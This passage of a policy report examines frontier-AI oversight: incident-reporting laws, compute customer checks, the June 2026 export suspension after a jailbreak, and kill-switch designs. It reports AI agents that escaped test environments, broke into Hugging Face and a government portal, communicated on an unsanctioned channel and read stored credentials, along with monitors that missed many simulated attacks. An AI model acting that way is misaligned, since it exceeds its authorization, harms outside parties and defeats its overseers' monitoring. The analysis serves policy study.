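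| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | None in the final act |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York's law and California's SB 53 require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and manages such risks, but it does not have to meet any particular standard. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 notes that developers need only explain whether and how they handle risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a company could lawfully publish a weak framework.

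A published framework is still useful because other people can compare the company's conduct with it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. An employee who sees the company skip a test it promised to run therefore has a specific violation to report.

SB 53 also covers internal deployment. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services their own summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that they must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In the invented case, the whole six weeks of internal use could fall between two summaries.

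Incident reports are supposed to arrive sooner, and they can be short. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, says New York's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether internal use was involved. Members of the public can also file reports. A developer in New York must report once it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

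In the invented case, an engineer discovered the agent's outside connection on 17 June. The deadline would be 2 July under California's law and 20 June under New York's, which would cut the response time from eighteen days to six.

But the developer might not have to report the event at all. SB 53 requires a report if the loss of control of a model or the theft of its parameters causes death or bodily injury, or if a catastrophic risk results in harm. If no such harm occurs, the developer must report only if a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to bring it out doesn't count. A manager who saw one unexplained connection to a server could honestly conclude that no report was due.

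The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended a narrow definition of a reportable incident to keep trivial reports from burying important ones. But a definition based on death and injury leaves out many near misses, which are often what an overseer most needs to hear about because they reveal a fault before it injures anyone.

The fines are small for companies of this size. BillTrack50 gives California's maximum fine as $1 million and New York's fine for repeat violations as $3 million. At $30,000 per H100 chip, those amounts would buy 33 and 100 chips, while the leading developers use hundreds of thousands. A lawsuit by the attorney general would bring publicity and demands for documents, which probably worry a developer more than the fine. Private citizens can't sue under the New York act.

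### What happens to a report

Incident reports in California go to the government. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't obtain them through records requests, and that companies may redact what they call trade secrets even from the versions that legislators and the governor see. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, allows but doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general to pass reports on to the federal government. Before doing so, they must give strong consideration to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

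The public gets an anonymized summary, without company names, once a year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Outsiders will then have one document, a year after the law took effect, from which to judge whether developers are obeying it.

Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be frank in its reports. It also protects detailed accounts of how an agent escaped its restrictions, which could help an attacker. But it keeps a report from people who might contradict it. If a developer describes a break-in as a brief test failure, the company whose servers the agent entered never sees that description and can't correct it.

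### Employees as a source

An employee can report an event that falls outside the legal definition of an incident without a manager's agreement. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a concern about a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has power over them or can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

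Many people who might see a problem are not in this group. The engineer who found the outside connection on 17 June may have been working on an ordinary product, with no safety duties. SB 53 would not clearly protect that engineer, though other employment laws might. New York's final act has no whistleblower protection, and legislators also dropped the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

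California's list of protected recipients also leaves out nonprofit evaluators such as METR, the organization at the center of OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in October. SB 53 therefore protects an employee more clearly for calling the attorney general than for answering an evaluator's question in conversation. This works poorly for routine problems, which employees are less likely to report to the attorney general and evaluators are more likely to understand.

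### Customer checks for compute providers

"Know your customer" rules require banks to find out who their customers are, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar scheme for cloud companies, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Cloud companies, which already meter how much compute their customers use, would also verify the identity of anyone renting enough to train a frontier model, keep records and alert the government to high-risk customers.

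The US Commerce Department proposed a version for foreign customers in January 2024. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI part of the proposal in January 2025.

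Egan and Heim were concerned with anyone who might train a dangerous model, and the 2024 proposal covered foreigners in general. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, has a narrower purpose. It aims to stop companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes from renting advanced chips that they are not allowed to buy. The bureau issued the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November.

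Renting computing power abroad had become the obvious way for Chinese companies to get around the export controls. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centers there served Chinese customers. These customers never owned the chips, so no chips crossed China's border for customs officers to find.

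**The threshold.** A seller now needs a license to ship advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP." A company is restricted if its headquarters, or that of its ultimate parent, is in Macau or one of 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. TPP stands for total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

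989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s would exceed it, and Voice of America gives a similar figure of about 330 advanced chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally repeals, had allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a license.

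A cluster of 758 H100s is very small for frontier AI. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, it would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. It uses less than one megawatt, so it is far too small for a building search to find, but customer checks can cover it if the customer rents openly.

Chip sellers must obtain and keep information about how a data center checks its own customers. Those checks have to cover indirect ownership, so that a restricted company can't rent through a subsidiary. If the data center refuses to answer, the seller is presumed to know of the forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Many rules let a seller who asks no questions plead ignorance later, but this presumption makes that defense harder to use.

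Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the checks extend to the customer's customers. For example, the rule applies if a data center in Malaysia rents chips to a Singaporean firm that trains a model for a company in Beijing. It also covers a customer that merely provides models to a restricted company. Existing contracts often give data centers no right to ask whom their customers serve, so many operators will have to renegotiate them.

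**What triggers contact with the government.** The main trigger here is the need for a license, whereas under a banking scheme it is a suspicious transaction. A data center that starts serving restricted companies above the threshold after the sale must also apply, even if the chips never move. Data centers that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that a pending application won't be enough.

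The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, and the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They could help with the chip tracking that Koopmanschap and Barten recommend, although they cover only five countries and don't describe what anyone computes.

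### Doubts about the rule

One difficulty is deciding which chips to count together. The threshold applies across "linked data centers," which share resources and balance work over a physical or digital network. Suppose five Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s from one operator. Their combined 1,000 chips exceed the limit, but no single company is near it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule leaves unclear whether the operator has to combine them.

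The legal basis is also open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have expanded its authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January. The bureau now claims that a 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the bureau's assertions about past deployments as "significant but contestable."

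The drafting history also suggests disagreement inside the administration. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not the bureau that has to enforce the rule, wrote it and directed its issue.

China objected the day after the announcement. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction," meaning that the United States was applying its law to dealings between China and third countries. Guo also said they ran counter to understandings between the two governments. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry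 threatened countermeasures. The threat came a few days before the two presidents were due to meet, when a first official dialogue on AI safety was also expected.

The jurisdictional complaint is a fairly accurate description of the rule. A Malaysian operator that uses chips already installed in Malaysia to serve a Chinese customer may now need permission from the US government. US officials would reply that the chips come from US technology and that the rule closes a route around existing controls. Whichever side is right, an overseer that relies on foreign companies' records needs those companies to cooperate, and their governments may tell them not to.

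### What a provider cannot see

A cloud provider knows which account is renting, how it pays, how many chips it uses and for how long. It usually can't read the customer's data, which may be encrypted and is often protected by contract. It may be able to guess from traffic and power use that a large training run is under way, but it would not know whether the model was learning to design proteins or to break into networks.

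The rule's exemption for recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, has this problem. National Law Review notes that the exemption covers only computing used exclusively for that purpose and requires a filing with the bureau. But the same chips could train a language model at night. An operator that wanted to verify the customer's claim would need some of the workload checks described earlier. According to its drafters' summary, the rule relies on due diligence instead.

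A provider also sees only its own share of a customer's activity. A restricted company that rents 700 H100s from each of two operators has access to 22.2 million TPP, nearly twice the threshold, while each operator counts only 11.1 million. If the company trains one model across both sites, the sites may well qualify as linked, but the operators may not know about each other. Banks have the same problem with customers who split deposits, and only someone who receives records from both banks can add them up.

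Peak speed is also an awkward measure because it ignores how long a customer uses the chips. A customer that uses 700 H100s for two years stays below the limit but can do about 320 times as much computing as one that exceeds it by renting 800 for a weekend. The compute reports proposed in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would avoid this problem by counting operations. However, a speed limit is simpler to apply on the day of the sale, when nobody yet knows how long the customer will stay.

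The rule has larger gaps in coverage. According to National Law Review, it doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. An American developer can also run any number of chips, at home or in Malaysia, without these checks revealing anything about its models. Risk under the rule depends on where a customer is headquartered, but in the incidents that drew most attention in 2026, the customer was a well-known American company whose identity was never in doubt.

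### How long the 2026 incidents took to come out

Four cases show roughly how slowly information reaches an overseer who has to wait for it. Where the table has "by" before a date, the developer disclosed or confirmed the event on that date and may have known about it earlier.

| Incident | Date of the event | When the developer knew | When the government or public knew | Delay from the event | Who brought it to light |
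|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Google's incident | May | By September | September | 93 to 152 days | Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | Government: 10 September | 84 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Break-in: 16 July | 5 days from the start | Hugging Face; OpenAI then traced it to its own agents |

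In the Anthropic case, models taking hacking tests broke into the systems of three real organizations because the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July. The Medicare case involved a portal of the US government's own health insurance program for older people, but the government heard about it only after 84 days.

In three of the four cases, the news came from the developer or came out only after the developer confirmed it, and this took about three months or longer. The exception was Hugging Face, which noticed an intrusion on its own servers and announced it three days after the attack ended. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, according to its incident report.

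A long delay can come from late discovery or late reporting. A reporting deadline shortens only the time between discovery and notice, so late discovery needs a different remedy. If OpenAI knew about the Medicare event on the day it happened, a 72-hour rule that covered it would have required a report by 21 June, 81 days before the government actually heard. If OpenAI instead found the event in old logs on 7 September, the same rule would have required a report by 10 September, which is when the government heard anyway.

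State law would not have guaranteed a faster warning even if the events had been discovered early. New York's act was not yet in force. None of these events is known to have killed or injured anyone, so whether SB 53 required a report would probably have depended on whether the model had deceived its developer in a sufficiently dangerous way. A report about a federal portal would have gone first to a California emergency office, which was allowed but not required to forward it to the federal government.

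Four incidents are too few for an average to mean much, and they are not a fair sample because the table can include only events that were found and disclosed. If an agent entered a server in March and nobody has noticed, the delay is still growing and the incident is missing from the table. This selection also makes diligent developers look worse than those that never search their old logs, because a careful search will find old incidents, and the developer will then have to report long delays.

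The delays also don't show how much sooner a close monitor would have acted. Anthropic's own staff had more access throughout than any evaluator has yet received, and the earliest of its breaches still took at least 91 days to become public. To catch a breach, an outside monitor would have had to be watching the right test in the right week. After the Hugging Face attack, METR's team needed AI agents to get through the material even though it knew which days to study. Live software that flagged unexpected outside connections might have caught some of these events within hours, but nobody has run that comparison.

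### What a lighter touch does well

Oversight from a distance costs little to start. California gave the work to an office that already handled emergencies, and New York will fund its new office through fees on developers. Companies already have most of the information in their billing systems, engineering notes and customer files, and an agency can read it without first hiring people qualified to work at a frontier developer.

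Oversight from a distance also exposes fewer secrets. The four items on New York's incident form include no model parameters, training data or code, and a thief who stole every report would learn much less than one who copied an embedded evaluator's laptop. This is a serious argument for developers worried about rivals or foreign spies. The argument is weaker for a large collection of detailed reports on failed safeguards, whose sensitivity is one reason California keeps its reports out of public records.

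The strongest point in favor of oversight from a distance may be its reach. Reporting duties can apply to every frontier developer at once, and the remote-access rule applies to data centers in any foreign country, most of which would never admit a resident American inspector. A thin check on nearly everyone can cover more of the risky activity than a thorough check on a few, particularly when the overseer doesn't yet know where the trouble will be.

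Outsiders also notice some harms before the developer does. Hugging Face's staff were monitoring its servers to protect them, at no cost to any regulator, and they raised the alarm before OpenAI had connected the attack with OpenAI's own agents. Thousands of companies have the same motive to protect their systems, but they can rarely observe models that developers are using internally.

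## Powers held in reserve: suspension, triggered inspection and emergency response

In July, Hugging Face's staff found that AI agents had broken into their servers, but they could not switch the agents off because they were running at OpenAI. People who notice a danger often lack the power to stop it. A government can prepare for this by holding powers in reserve, but to make them usable it needs a trigger, legal authority, trained staff, a technical means of stopping the system, and rehearsal. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Canadian legislators that building an off-switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development." He wanted governments to have the option of using one.

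A trigger is the event or finding that allows an agency to act. A trigger such as ten deaths is easy to establish, but it allows the agency to act only after people have died. A finding of imminent risk can allow it to act before anyone is harmed, though experts may disagree about whether the risk exists. Legislators also have to decide who gives the order, whom it binds and when a court can review it. The agency's staff need to know the developer's systems well enough to recognize a false alarm, and they need to know which engineer to call at night.

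Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a powerful model runs across many computers, so operators cannot stop it by unplugging one machine. They therefore need controls at several levels. One product, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. Operators also have to keep the controls out of the agent's reach. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems in July, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

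Rehearsals find faults before they do much harm. US nuclear plants hold a full emergency exercise with local authorities every two years. An AI agency could order a developer to stop running a minor model and time how long it takes. If the US government had tried this with Anthropic before June 2026, it would have learned that the company couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones.

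### Response time in hours and in weeks

Response time consists of detection, decision and execution, and an agency gains most by shortening whichever takes longest. OpenAI's new emergency procedure mainly shortens the decision. According to Axios, an AI monitor reads the agents' chain of thought and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

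Suppose the monitor takes 15 minutes to flag a problem, the responders use their full 30 minutes, and closing the sessions and revoking the credentials takes another 45:

0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.5 hours

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. With the invented times above, the agents would have stopped 75 minutes after that alert, nearly 23 hours before the breach. But OpenAI made its estimate after studying the incident, and the next one may produce less obvious signs.

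The actual response took weeks. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the unsanctioned message board in late May, and also saw some forbidden internet access. On 5 July, OpenAI detected a security incident. Its security team closed a route by which agents could gain extra permissions, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the affected system. Hacking tests then resumed. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

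The attack on Hugging Face began six days later. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident.

Even if the first sighting was as late as 31 May, 50 days passed before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. A faster decision rule would have saved almost none of that time. OpenAI had part of the evidence in May, but detection is complete only when the evidence reaches someone who understands it and can act. If a government had then waited 15 days for a report, the full time allowed, and taken one more day to act, the total could have reached 66 days.

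Response times also cover only detected events. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running ten trials of each. According to Axios, the monitoring never caught half of them and caught only eight every time. It caught the other twelve in some trials but not others, so repeated checks might help with those. The 20 it never caught would not have triggered any emergency procedure. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results don't measure how often the monitoring would miss ordinary misbehavior.

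### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026, the US government used a reserve power to force Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards on 9 June, and on the same day released Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

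The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After the government learned of the researchers' report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, requiring a license before any foreign person could have access to either model. The requirement also covered foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

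The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Older models stayed available. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software lost access without warning, as did the partners using Mythos 5 for defense.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs an export license and takes effect without a public rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a license requirement where an item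 might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considers it novel to treat a model itself as a controlled item, or remote access to one as an export. The second ground concerns particular countries, yet the order covered every foreign person worldwide. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the model's parameters or source code. The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The Review's counterexample is that an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from compiled software, but the regulations don't treat giving that software to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

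In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government's legal position and called the framework at least "facially plausible," partly because dangerous answers might count as controlled technology. One customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks also hoped the flaw would be fixed quickly and the model returned to general release.

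In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

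On 26 June, the department let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

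Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement but, Spencer Fane notes, gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

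Much of the government's reasoning is still not public. Bloomberg published the June order, but not the technical evaluation behind it. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked the department whether it had judged other models by the same standard, when it first raised its concern with Anthropic, and who could restore access. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments and that the letter had needed no review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments are also not public.

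The government acted within three days of the models' release, and Anthropic carried out the order within hours. But the order affected far more people than it was meant to stop, and it might have missed a danger inside the company because it restricted only foreign persons. American engineers could lawfully have kept using both models internally, so in the invented case, such an order would not have switched off an agent that American staff were running.

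### Designs for a lawful stop

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over providers of general-purpose models, which it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If these do not settle whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, with independent experts and access to source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses at any of these stages up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

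It is unclear how far the Commission has gone in using these powers. It doesn't have to announce a request for information, so an inquiry could be under way without the public knowing, whereas users would notice a recall of a popular model within minutes. The procedure suits disputes that can wait weeks or months while officials gather evidence, but it is too slow for an agent that is already attacking someone's servers.

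The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would allow a faster stop. It would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut a model down. After a "covered incident," the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The developer would have to preserve the model's parameters and records, and the government would check compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic means. Disobeying an order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day.

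The developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The bill's definitions leave two gaps that matter for internal deployment. First, a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face attack began during a test. The bill describes red-teaming, one form of such testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether the attack was covered. Second, the bill covers companies that offer the technology to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Read literally, this could exclude a model that its developer uses only internally. The Secretary could fix both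 definitions by rule, but the gaps should be closed before an emergency.

Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge in Washington, D.C. suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, according to a Politico report relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The judge could do so only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing losses above $1 billion or leaving more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

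Under Anthropic's proposed bill, independent evaluators would register with the department and review developers periodically. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. If an evaluator noticed something alarming in the second week of a two-month review but waited until the end to report it, the department might not hear about it for about seven weeks. The bill would work better in an emergency if evaluators had to report such findings immediately. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the text as an early, private draft, so the deadline may change.

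| Design | What allows a stop | Who decides | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | The department's own finding of risk, with no published standard | Commerce Department | No appeal set out in the settlement; a customer sued |
| EU AI Act | A breach of duties, or serious concern about a systemic risk | European Commission | EU courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Reconsideration and an appeals court, after the order |
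| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk above set levels of harm | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | A judge decides before the stop |

The June order would have been difficult to justify under either American bill. Nobody had reported an incident of the kind the AI Kill Switch Act covers. Anthropic's draft would have required evidence of a danger far greater than the minor vulnerabilities the company says the jailbreak exposed. That may be a merit if the order was a mistake. But a $1 billion threshold could also prevent the government from acting on early signs of a real loss of control, before anyone can estimate the damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary of Commerce could act on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

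### When developers stop themselves

Apart from June's, the longest halts of 2026 were the companies' own decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reported that the company had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

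After a further incident in September, OpenAI paused much more of its work. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

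A developer can stop its own work more precisely than a government can. Anthropic could pause the training environments that worried it and leave the rest running, whereas the Commerce Department's order cut off everyone's access to two models. A developer also does not need a court or a new statute to act, and its staff already know the system.

The company that decides when the danger has passed also loses money each day it waits. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the incident behind the broader pause came 23 days later. No outside body was responsible for judging whether the new safeguards were good enough, though the later incident doesn't prove that the restart was a mistake. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack did have some outside involvement. OpenAI (2026) said that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and that the security company CrowdStrike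 was helping to validate the findings. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only one week in July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes, so their work could not show whether a training pause in August was complete.

Power use would not confirm a pause in training either, because a developer can switch the idle chips to serving customers. An overseer would need job logs or sensors that distinguish training from inference. A shelved release is easier to check because customers know whether they can use the model, but they can't see whether the company's own engineers still use it.

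### How reserve powers fail

An overseer may have a power that nobody is willing to use. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of another. Inspectors can arrive in the country 12 hours after notifying it, and the host then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so with the shortest notice they should be inside within five days. But no state has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997.

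Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 with Russia as its ally. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, yet no member demanded a challenge inspection. A state that accuses another of running a secret AI project would have similar reasons to hesitate, since it might have to reveal how it knew, and the accused could demand an inspection of its data centers in return.

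Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would remove one obstacle, but the sensors would have to be much more reliable than today's. A false alarm could send inspectors into a rival's most secret building, and a few false alarms might persuade states to leave the agreement.

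The host can also refuse an inspection. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The request confirmed that something was wrong, but it didn't get inspectors into the sites.

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to VOA (2026), it was not yet operational on 16 November, days before the two countries' presidents were due to meet, and contact still depended largely on senior officials reaching each other directly. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese network, an engineer in California might need to pass a warning up to a cabinet secretary before anyone in Beijing heard that it was an accident. A staffed channel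 with an agreed format for warnings would remove several of those steps.

Open-weight models also cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. A regulator has to stop the release before publication, so a reserve power that can be used only after harm occurs is of little use against these models.

Switching off a model that hospitals and power companies depend on may cause some of the damage the order is meant to prevent. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider this risk, along with lesser measures such as slowing the model or moving users to an earlier version. Moving users is an option only if the developer has kept the earlier version ready and its customers have tried using it.

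### Whether an unused power can deter

Supporters of reserve powers reply that these powers can influence developers even if the government never uses them. A developer that expects a suspension may delay a risky release or fix a fault before the government hears of it. Kessler made this argument at the July hearing, when a member asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary program. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

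OpenAI's behavior in June fits the argument. While Anthropic's models were still under restriction, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed reluctantly, saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default." OpenAI might have agreed anyway, because the administration had set up a voluntary early-access program before the suspension. But it had just watched a competitor lose its best models, which gave it good reason to accept the request.

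A power that nobody has ever used is harder to judge. No state has requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, which could mean that the threat of one keeps most states honest, or that violators know no one will request one. Syria's record suggests that at least some governments did not take the threat seriously. The June suspension made the American threat more believable, but without a published standard, developers may learn to please the officials in charge rather than make their models safer.

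Deterrence also works only on people's choices. The prospect of suspension can persuade a company to run a test it would otherwise skip, or to spend more on monitoring. It has no effect on an agent that has already escaped its controls undetected, and neither the company nor the government can suspend that agent until someone finds it.

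## What close monitoring costs and who bears it

Detecting an escaped agent early requires monitoring before anything goes wrong, which costs money even in a year without incidents. Wages are the easiest expense to calculate. Close monitoring can also delay work, slow the chips, expose secrets, burden small companies and give power to whoever runs it. Researchers have measured some of these effects on real hardware, but most of the other figures are estimates from models, or guesses.

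### What an evaluator costs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives rough prices for the four AI Assurance Levels it sets out. A level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while continuous work at level 3 or 4 could cost several million dollars a year. The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to these numbers. Automation may lower the prices, but auditors may also need more computing power as the stakes rise.

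Wages may not be the largest cost, judging by the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. If they earned $500,000 for a year of 250 working days, their pay for that time would come to about $36,000. The AI agents that read transcripts for them cost roughly $400,000. Even if each researcher had spent another 30 working days on the report, their total pay would have been little more than half that amount.

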